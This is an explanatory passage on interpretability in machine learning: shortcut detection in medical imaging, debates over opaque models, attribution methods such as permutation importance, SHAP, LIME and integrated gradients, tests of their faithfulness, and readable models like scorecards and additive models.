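Testing a model on data from a new source is the most direct way to check whether a pattern carries over, and many models fail. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that researchers built many models to detect COVID-19 during the pandemic, but very few performed well in real clinical tests. A good score at a second hospital rules out shortcuts that exist only at the first, but not those that both hospitals share. If doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a network that detects drains will do well everywhere but miss patients who have not been treated yet. A bad score does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut, since the second hospital may have blurrier images or sicker patients.

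Stratifying means dividing the cases by a suspected confounder and testing the model within each group. The network that only recognises the clinic has an AUC of 0.63 on all patients together, but 0.5 within each clinic, which is no better than chance. The scanner is another obvious confounder to check. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that the model of scanner can strongly predict which patients have a hip fracture. But researchers can only stratify by what somebody has recorded, and the groups soon become too small. Five factors with four levels each make 1,024 groups, so even 25,000 X-rays would leave an average of about 24 in each.

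Software can look for shortcuts automatically, but it needs checking too. Cajas and colleagues tested 12 shortcut-detection methods on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but it also meant missing a weak shortcut of 0.2 standard deviations, which only five methods detected.

Labels that the input could not plausibly predict can serve as negative controls. If a network can predict bean avoidance from knee X-rays with an AUC of 0.63, then an AUC of 0.65 for some disease, from the same images, is weak evidence that the disease shows in the knee. The control has to be a real label such as diet. Shuffled labels have no connection with the clinic either, so a network would score 0.5 on them and the clinic's influence would stay hidden. (Shuffling is a good way to catch a laboratory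 that let its test patients help to choose the features.)

A negative control cannot identify which shortcut a network uses. An implausible label may also have a real connection with the body. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees, so a network might predict beer drinking partly from real anatomy. A network that fails to predict whether patients eat beans may still use a shortcut to predict arthritis, if the clinics' patients differ in arthritis but not in diet.

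Researchers can also alter the input, most simply by covering part of the image, and watch how the output changes. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. The AUCs on the masked images were strong evidence of shortcuts for the chest X-rays. They showed no sign of shortcuts for glaucoma, an eye disease, but a model may still be using the wrong feature within the right region.

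A more precise method is to add a disease to an image. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that edits a chest X-ray according to a written prompt. They took X-rays without findings, added one condition to each, and ran existing diagnostic models on the results. In every model they tested, adding one condition changed the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. The models had apparently learned that people with one disease tend to have more, which helps on average but doesn't justify reporting a hernia because a patient has fluid in the lungs.

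Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than a comparable model's on X-rays from the training source and one other collection, and it improved on five of six conditions in external tests. The correction went somewhat too far. Each edited image had only one added condition, and the new model tended to miss a disease when another was present.

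An alteration test is convincing only if the edit changes one thing. When the tool added fluid to the lungs, radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images, so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart was correct in those cases. The test also covers only the alterations somebody thinks of. Each of these four methods can rule out particular shortcuts, but none can prove that a model is free of them. A pattern that passes all four is much more credible than one that has passed only an ordinary held-out test.

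### The argument that accuracy is enough

If a pattern does survive such tests, people may have good reason to use it even though nobody recognises it. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that his colleagues should judge models by how well they predict and stop favouring simple ones for being easy to interpret. The philosopher Alex John London applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), and Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, questioned whether interpretability matters for its own sake in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

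1. People want a prediction because they have a decision to make, and what matters most about the decision is how well it turns out.
2. Tests on new cases can show how often a model is right, even if nobody knows which pattern it uses.
3. Choosing a less accurate model leads to more wrong decisions, and some of these harm people.
4. The explanations that experts can offer are often less reliable than the results of careful tests.
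5. People can achieve the other things they want from an explanation, such as detecting discrimination, by other means.
6. So if tests have shown that a model is more accurate than the alternatives, people are justified in using it without recognising its pattern.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus or trend. They quote London's view that medicine's knowledge of underlying causes "is in its infancy", so doctors routinely make decisions they cannot explain. Other authors in the review point out that doctors rely on trials when they prescribe metformin for diabetes and paracetamol for pain, because nobody fully understands how these drugs work.

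Blackman and Veerapen point out that models people can understand are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. But developers with limited data do not know which models are best, and considering only understandable ones may lead them to a better model than they would otherwise have chosen, as Rudin recalls from Con Edison.

Accuracy also does not guarantee good decisions. A critic quoted in the review objects that doctors respond differently to a computer's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice, so a more accurate tool may not make patients healthier. Researchers could test whether it does, without knowing what pattern the model uses, by assigning some doctors to work with the tool and others to work without it, then comparing their patients' health.

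### Changed conditions, errors and appeals

The comparison with drugs is weakest when conditions change. Another critic in the review notes that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting eye disease in diabetics outperformed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting made many of the images impossible to grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the data and how developers tested the model. They argue that a doctor can check whether a patient resembles the people in the training data without knowing how the model works, and that a model with a sensible explanation can also fail in new conditions, as Google Flu Trends did.

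Software can help to check how closely a new patch resembles the training patches. Pizzochero and Ratti measured the distance between each new patch and its ten nearest training patches in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. If a hospital sent every patch above 0.19 to a pathologist, it would catch about half of the errors, but it would also send somewhat more than a tenth of the correctly classified patches. It would miss the other half of the errors because those patches are too similar to the training patches to be flagged.

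Knowing what pattern a model uses matters more when people have to wait longer to check its predictions. The CDC's flu figures arrived within a couple of weeks, so anyone could have noticed that Google's estimates had drifted and corrected them. A model that predicts heart attacks over ten years can't be corrected this way, because by the time its accuracy is known, the treatments and the patients have changed. Its accuracy has been proven only under conditions that may no longer exist, so there is more reason to ask what the pattern is and whether it is likely to last.

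Supporters also say that explanations help people find and correct errors, as when developers noticed that a model treated asthma as protection against pneumonia. Blackman and Veerapen doubt that doctors can do this reliably in daily work, citing recent findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. But developers who spend months looking for faults in a model are more likely to find them than a doctor with a few minutes per patient, so these findings do not count against developers using explanations.

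A doctor who disagrees with an opaque model can only use their error rates to decide which of them to trust. Suppose the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the model in 90%, their errors are independent, and the answer is yes or no. When they disagree, the model is right about 69% of the time (0.18 out of 0.26). Following the model is the better policy, but it will be wrong in nearly a third of these cases, and the doctor cannot tell which. Knowing the model's reasons might help the doctor identify them, particularly if the doctor knows something about the patient that the model was not given.

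People affected by a model's decisions may be owed an explanation, however accurate the model is. Some publications in the review argue that patients need to understand how a decision was made to consent to treatment or appeal the decision. Blackman and Veerapen answer that consent has never required this. Doctors treat conditions whose cause nobody knows, and they diagnose some diseases only by excluding others. Blackman and Veerapen also think that many critics confuse an opaque model with one that acts on its own. If a doctor makes the decision and uses the model as one source of advice, the patient can still ask the doctor for reasons. They do find a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own.

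This reply works best when the patient is free to refuse. It is weaker when the decision allocates something scarce, such as a bed in intensive care, because the person who goes without has to contest somebody else's choice. If the doctor followed the model mainly because it is usually right, that is the honest reason to give, and it has nothing to do with that patient. People can still check the inputs, correct a mistake in the record and run the model again, and an outside body can compare error rates between groups. These checks would reveal a wrong date of birth or a model that fails one group more often, but a patient whose record is correct would still not learn why the model ranked someone else higher.

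## Measuring which inputs matter

A patient who wants to know why a model ranked someone else higher might be satisfied with a list of the record entries that counted most. Attribution methods produce such lists by scoring how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. Most only require running the model on altered inputs, so they work even when nobody understands the model.

But "contribution" has several exact meanings. It can mean how much the score changes if a word occurs once more. For "free" in the three-word spam filter, this is the word's weight, 1.2. It can also mean how much of a message's score is due to the word, which depends on what the message is compared with. Two occurrences of "free" contribute 2.4 compared with an empty message, but only 1.8 compared with an average message, in which the word occurs 0.5 times. A third meaning is how many more mistakes the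 filter would make without the word. This depends on the mail, because a word that never occurs cannot prevent any mistakes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the methods that score inputs for single predictions and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Each method's definition of importance depends on choices such as what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent.

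### Shuffling one column at a time

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. An analyst records the model's error on held-out cases, then shuffles the values of one feature among those cases, so that each patient gets, say, another patient's blood pressure, and records the error again. The average increase in error over many shuffles is the feature's importance. The model does not need retraining, and the shuffled column contains the same values in a different order.

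Shuffling one input at a time works badly when a pattern consists of many weak signals. In the invented blood test with 2,500 independent measurements and an AUC of 0.96, shuffling one measurement lowers the AUC by about 0.00006, which no realistic test could detect. An analyst who tried all 2,500 this way would conclude that none of them mattered, yet shuffling half of them together would lower the AUC to 0.77.

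In *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, Lee, Sood and Craven (2018) test groups of features as well as single ones. They arrange the features in a tree, test the largest groups first, and test a group's members only if the group matters. In one application, random forests used 547 stretches of a herpes virus's genome to predict how severe an eye disease each of 65 strains would cause in mice. For eyelid inflammation, the tests narrowed the genome down to 40 places. Six were groups of neighbouring stretches that mattered together, although the tests could not single out any one stretch within them.

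The other application was a neural network that predicted asthma attacks from the records of 28,101 patients, with an AUC of 0.757. Here Lee and colleagues erased diagnoses instead of shuffling them. Their tests identified 2,120 diagnoses and groups of diagnoses that mattered. The list was statistically careful but far too long to serve as an explanation. When they erased all the information in the records, the number of visits remained, and this was informative enough to give the network an AUC of 0.537.

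When features overlap, shuffling can also give different results for two models that make identical predictions on all real cases. Suppose a yes-or-no feature determines the label exactly, half of the cases are "yes", and the data contain the feature in two identical columns. If a model uses only the first column, shuffling that column lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.5, and shuffling the second changes nothing. If a model averages the columns, shuffling either one lowers the AUC only to about 0.88, because the other still holds the information.

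Shuffling also creates cases that could not exist, such as a patient with one person's height and another's weight. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Hooker and Mentch which found that this can make permutation importance highly misleading. The model was not trained on such cases, so the importance score depends partly on how it extrapolates to them.

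### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over many cases. To explain one prediction, many analysts use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing what a group earns among its members. Suppose Ann earns 60 alone, Ben earns 20 alone, and they earn 100 together. If Ann arrives first, she adds 60 and Ben adds 40. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ann adds 80. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add in the two orders, which is 70 for Ann and 30 for Ben.

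For p players, let v(S) be what a group S earns. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

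- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same to every group get the same share.
- *Dummy*: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if two games are combined by adding their earnings, each player's share is the sum of the shares in the separate games.

The proof starts with a game that pays 1 if everyone in some team T is present and 0 otherwise. By the first three axioms, players outside T must get nothing and those inside must share the 1 equally. Every other game is a sum of such team games, each multiplied by a positive or negative number, so additivity determines the division in those games too.

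In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the model's output is what they earn together. Unlike a company with one person absent, most models cannot run with an input missing. An analyst therefore has to define v(S), the output when only the features in S are known, and the Shapley axioms do not determine how.

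The simplest way to handle absent features is to set them to fixed reference values, known as a baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary this can be. They take a linear model in which one feature is a person's gender, and use zero as the baseline for every feature. For a male subject, being male gets a score of 0 if the data record "male" as 0, but −10 if they record it as 1, even though the model and the man are the same in both cases.

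Most analysts instead average the output over many possible values of the absent features. The marginal version draws these values from the data without regard to the known features, while the conditional version draws only values that fit those features. For a patient known to weigh 50 kg, the marginal version may use any height in the data, while the conditional version mostly uses the heights of light people. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions of v(S) are equal only if the features are independent.

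### A model with an exact copy of its input

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a small example. A model's output is x₁, and a second input, x₂, always equals x₁ but is not used in the calculation. Suppose that both inputs average 0 and that both are 1 in the case being explained. The prediction to be divided between them is then 1.

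| Known features | Expected output, marginal version | Expected output, conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | **1** | **0.5** |
| **Score of x₂** | **0** | **0.5** |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal version draws x₁ from all the data, which gives an average of 0. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output is already 1. Whichever input comes first therefore gets all the credit, and each input comes first in half of the orders.

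With k identical columns, each comes first in 1/k of the orders and scores 1/k. Suppose there are 20 such columns and the model also adds an unrelated input that contributes 0.1. Each column scores 0.05, so the unrelated input ranks first, although the copied signal contributes ten times as much. Neighbouring pixels in an image are often near-copies of one another, so pixels that share a strong signal can rank low for the same reason.

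The marginal version avoids this here only because the model uses a single column. Training could equally well have produced (x₁ + x₂)/2, which gives the same predictions, and the marginal scores would then be 0.5 and 0.5. The weights of correlated features in a regression are unstable in the same way.

### Which question each version answers

The marginal version measures how the output would change if someone changed one of the model's inputs and left the others alone. Janzing and colleagues think this is the right thing to measure. They distinguish a person's real properties from the numbers entered into the model. Changing those numbers changes the output regardless of what causes what in the outside world, so an analyst can calculate marginal scores without a theory of how the real properties are related.

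The conditional version shows how much a feature's value reveals about the output, even if the model doesn't use that feature. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature its developers had deliberately left out.

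Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, treat the same behaviour as useful for some purposes. They trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years, without using body-mass index. The conditional scores nevertheless gave body-mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the excluded feature were race, an auditor might want exactly this warning, since a model can discriminate through substitutes. (A simple table of correlations would also reveal many of these substitutes.)

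They argue that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the model or the data, and they tested both uses. For the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, and ranked each applicant's features by their scores. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one by one from the top of the list. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the marginal score of a feature is

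φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight and μᵢ the average, and this is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets the feature to its average. The test also doesn't show that an applicant could make the change.

For the second use, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and invented a drug response that was the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then trained a lasso model to predict the response. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal scores. The conditional ranking gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated neighbour, and a biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want to see them. Marginal scores can also spread credit across correlated genes if the biologist trains the model with a different penalty that spreads weight across them.

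Kumar and colleagues are less satisfied with this division of labour and call the choice a catch-22. The marginal version runs the model on impossible inputs, as shuffling does. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, an analyst who sets the first two to 2 and 3 and draws the third from the data will nearly always get a number other than 6. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP software generates, so the scores made the models look fair.

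The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but an analyst then has to decide which features to include as players. Suppose a filter outputs 1 if a message contains both "free" and "winner", and 0 otherwise, and both words are so rare that knowing a message contains one of them hardly changes the expected output. For a message with both words, each word gets a score of about one half. If a second column also records "winner", the score for "free" rises to about two thirds, and each "winner" column gets about one sixth. The total for "winner" falls from about one half to one third, although the filter's output is the same for every message.

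It is also hard to estimate which values of the unknown features fit the known ones. The direct method averages the model's output over past cases that match the known values exactly, but such cases can be rare, since few people are, for example, exactly 179.2 cm tall. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value occurs only once, no other case matches, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and all features end up with equal scores. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features got identical scores.

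Chen, Covert and colleagues reply that these difficulties are not unique to Shapley values. Any method has to decide how to divide credit among correlated features, and ordinary regression has the same trouble with its weights. In their view, the marginal and conditional versions cover the two most common reasons for wanting an explanation. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it is less help to someone who receives a list of scores without being told which version produced it.

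### Two to the power p

The Shapley formula uses v(S) for every subset S of the features, and p features have 2ᵖ subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, which are easy to evaluate. Seventy-nine features have about 6 × 10²³, and a computer that evaluated a million subsets per second would need about 19 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

In practice, software estimates the scores from a sample. One method draws random orders, adds the features one at a time and averages what each contributes. Another, KernelSHAP, draws random subsets of features and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting some subsets more heavily than others so that the sum's coefficients approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. Sampling makes the scores vary between runs, and halving this random error takes about four times as many samples. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several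 such methods. On data with 10 and 79 features, a form of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with the features it leaves out approached the exact values fastest. On data with 280 features, many of which contributed almost nothing, it worked better to use most of the samples on the features whose contributions varied most.

Software can also use the model's structure to calculate scores faster. For a linear model, each marginal score takes one subtraction and one multiplication, so scoring all 2,500 measurements in the blood test takes a fraction of a second. In a decision tree, each final branch depends only on the few features tested on the way to it. The TreeSHAP algorithm uses this to calculate exact marginal scores in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of comparison cases. No such shortcut gives exact scores for large neural networks in general.

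### Local fits and gradients

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains a prediction with a simple model that is accurate only near the case in question. To explain why a filter flagged an email, the software makes many copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the filter on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the filter's outputs, in which copies closer to the original count for more. The weights in this sum are the scores. If f is the filter, g the weighted sum and π(z) the closeness of a copy z to the original, the software looks for the g that minimises

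Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

plus a penalty that keeps g short.

LIME's result depends on how close the altered copies must be to the original case. Suppose a loan model ignores income up to €20,000 and adds one point for each further €1,000. An applicant earns €19,000. If LIME uses altered copies with incomes within €500 of that figure, income gets a score of zero. If it uses incomes spread evenly up to €10,000 on either side, the best straight line rises by about 0.43 points per €1,000. Both lines describe the model correctly over their own range, but only the second would lead the applicant to think that a higher income could help.

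Gradient-based methods use a neural network's own calculations. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is how fast the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which developers already use for training, calculates the gradients for every pixel in one backward pass, so the method takes little computation even for large images. A picture of the sizes of these gradients is called a saliency map.

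A gradient can be zero even when an input is decisive. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

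In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

The baseline is again a choice. If it is a black image, xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero however much they affect the network's output. On a chest X-ray, air around a collapsed lung appears dark, so the map could leave out part of the finding. Some researchers use a blurred copy of the image as the baseline instead.

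Even with the same model, input and baseline, these methods can give different scores. Take the model f = x₁ × x₂², an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0):

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All of these results are correct. The output is 0 if either input is missing, so Shapley values give both inputs equal credit. Integrated gradients gives more credit to x₂ because the output responds more strongly to x₂ at every point along the line.

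### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call this descriptive accuracy and distinguish it from relevance, which is whether the explanation gives a particular audience any insight. A doctor may readily accept a heat map over a tumour even if it is unfaithful. Checking faithfulness is hard because nobody knows the correct explanation for an opaque model, so the best-known tests look for cases where a method must be wrong.

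In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency maps. A map that describes what a network has learned should change when its trained weights are replaced. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces much sharper pictures, hardly did. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training cases right, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation failed this test too. Its maps mostly showed the edges in the image, which people easily mistake for an explanation because objects have edges.

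Failing these tests is a serious problem for a method, but some similarity between the maps is harmless. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the outline of a bright object can remain visible even when the network is random. Passing is only weak evidence that a method works, since a method that produced new random noise for every network would also pass.

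Researchers can also compare the methods with one another. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, as the table above shows. Rank correlation also counts a swap between two trivial features as much as a swap between the two most important ones. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct, and ask researchers to report the assumptions behind each set of scores. But a bank with six explanations to choose from could show a customer whichever one best suits the bank.

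Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published impossibility theorems in 2024 that apply to scoring methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. In these methods, the scores add up to the prediction, and a feature's score in a sum of models is the sum of its scores in each model. If the models can be complicated enough, such a score may be no better than guessing for deciding whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. For example, the models f = x and f = 3x − 2x² both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With one feature and a baseline of 0, any method whose scores add up to the prediction must give x a score of 1 in both models at x = 1. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

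The scores are still correct under the theorems, because 1 is how much the output differs from the baseline. The theorems show that using the scores to answer a different question is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that someone with a specific question simply run the model repeatedly with relevant changes to the input. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether €1,000 more income would help can ask the bank to enter the higher figure.

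More recently, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) compared models instead of methods in *Rashomon in the Streets*. Using 2,131 real driving scenes, they trained models to identify which nearby object had caused a car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. They kept every model that performed within 5% of the best one of its type, which left 100 tree models and 32 neural networks. They then used SHAP to rank about 40 features, such as an object's distance and direction of movement, by their influence in each model.

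Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings and is 1 if they are all identical. It averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks. Random rankings by 32 models would give about 0.03, so the networks hardly agreed at all. These averages correspond to a mean rank correlation of about 0.31 between two tree models and about 0.04 between two networks. Agreement was higher on correct predictions, where W was 0.40 for the tree models and 0.14 for the networks. The tree models also agreed fairly well on the few most influential features.

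Equally accurate models may use different features, so this result doesn't show that SHAP was unfaithful. An engineer can use SHAP scores to debug one network, but has little reason to think that they show what matters on the road. Spieker and colleagues suggest looking for features that rank highly across many good models.

### Whether scores help people

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. In a randomised experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using short case descriptions that included a chest X-ray. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Seeing a model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw heat maps of the areas that influenced the model.

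The clinicians also saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making one overdiagnose pneumonia in patients over 80. These predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The maps for the biased models often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, but the clinicians did not reliably take this as a warning. The experiment tested only one kind of explanation, and only on clinicians, not developers looking for faults in a model.

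### Where and how much, but not what

Attribution is most informative when each input has a name. If "trouble tickets last year" accounts for most of a manhole's score, a manager at Con Edison knows what to look up. Pixels have no such names, so a heat map over the lower left of an X-ray does not show whether the network responded to bone density, tissue texture or the machine's settings, all of which affect the same pixels. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the areas of X-rays that most influenced the prediction of race, they learned something about where the information was, but not what it was.

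Even accurate scores can fail to show how a network combines its inputs. Suppose one network adds the brightness of two pixels, a + b, and another computes 2ab, which is zero if either pixel is black. If both pixels have a brightness of 1, each network outputs 2. Measured against a black baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each pixel a score of 1 in either network. These scores are correct and complete, but they are the same for a network that measures total brightness and one that detects two bright pixels together. An engineer could distinguish the networks by turning one pixel black, which lowers the first output to 1 and the second to 0. An image with 100,000 pixels has far too many combinations to test this way, so the engineer first needs some idea of which patterns the network might detect.

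## Replacing the model with one that people can read

Some models are simple enough for people to read how they combine their inputs, which attribution scores do not show. Such a model might be a list of five yes-or-no questions. Developers can keep an opaque model and train a readable one, called a surrogate, to match its outputs. They can also replace the opaque model with a readable one trained to match the known answers in the original data.

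### Imitations that give the wrong reasons

Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses every loan applicant from certain postcodes and approves everyone else, regardless of income. In those postcodes 95% of applicants earn less than €30,000, and everywhere else 95% earn more. An analyst trains a surrogate on the applicants' finances but not their addresses, and it learns to refuse anyone who earns less than €30,000. The surrogate agrees with the opaque model on 95% of applicants but gives the wrong reason for every decision. A refused applicant who relied on the surrogate's explanation might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again.

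Even a surrogate that is given every input may use different ones from the model. If two columns are identical, the surrogate may use one and the model the other, and they will still agree on every recorded case. High agreement also means little when one answer is rare. A surrogate that flags no manholes agrees 96% of the time with a model that flags 4% of them.

Surrogates are still useful for guessing how a model works. A regulator who can only send cases to a model and see its answers can collect thousands of those answers and use them as labels to train a surrogate. If the surrogate relies on income, the regulator can change the income in a few cases and send them to the model again to see whether its answers change. But if a surrogate agreed with the model on every possible input, including altered ones, the bank could use it instead of the model.

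A readable replacement has no gap between its explanation and how it works, because the explanation is the calculation that produces the answer. The main dispute is about how much accuracy people lose by using one.

### Scorecards, trees and curves

A scorecard is a weighted sum with few features and whole-number weights. A hypothetical scorecard for manholes adds 3 points for two or more trouble tickets in the past year, adds 2 for cables over 60 years old, and subtracts 2 for a recent inspection. A manhole that meets all three conditions gets 3 points, which a manager can check without a calculator.

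Finding a good card is harder than training an ordinary weighted sum. Rounding the ordinary weights can ruin the model, since three weights of 0.4 all round to zero although together they can add 1.2 to a score. Trying every card takes too long, because Con Edison's 106 predictors allow about 10 trillion cards that use five features and nonzero points from −5 to 5. As Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) note in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst cases as the problem grows.

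A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. If each case goes through at most three yes-or-no questions, the tree has at most eight end points. Each end point gives a prediction, usually the most common label among the training cases that reached it. Traditional programs build the tree by picking the question that best separates the labels at that step, then repeating this within each group. This method can miss good trees. For the disease that is present exactly when two yes-or-no features differ, a tree that uses both features is always right, but neither feature separates the labels on its own, so the program may not start with either.

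An additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a weight:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Training determines the shape of each curve fᵢ. To score a case, a person reads the height of each curve at the case's value for that feature, then adds the heights and a constant. A weighted sum is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting whether people will commit another crime. The risk should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot represent. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as heat maps.

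### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's data sets they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

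The team worried about a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Another program, less accurate but readable, had found it in the data. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably true. They considered asthma a serious risk, so patients who had it usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a model had sent asthmatics home because of this pattern, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

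The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same rule. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but nobody could tell which similar rules the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

An ordinary test on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out asthmatics had received intensive care too. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana nevertheless describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual treatment, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen without it.

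For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the old project and held out another 4,352 for testing. The model had a term for each of 46 features and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Age contributed −0.27 to the score of a patient under 50 and +0.35 to that of a patient aged 86. If the risk would otherwise be 10%, these contributions change it to about 8% and 14% respectively. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

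The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to a fault in the data. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently 0 stood for any rate that staff considered normal.

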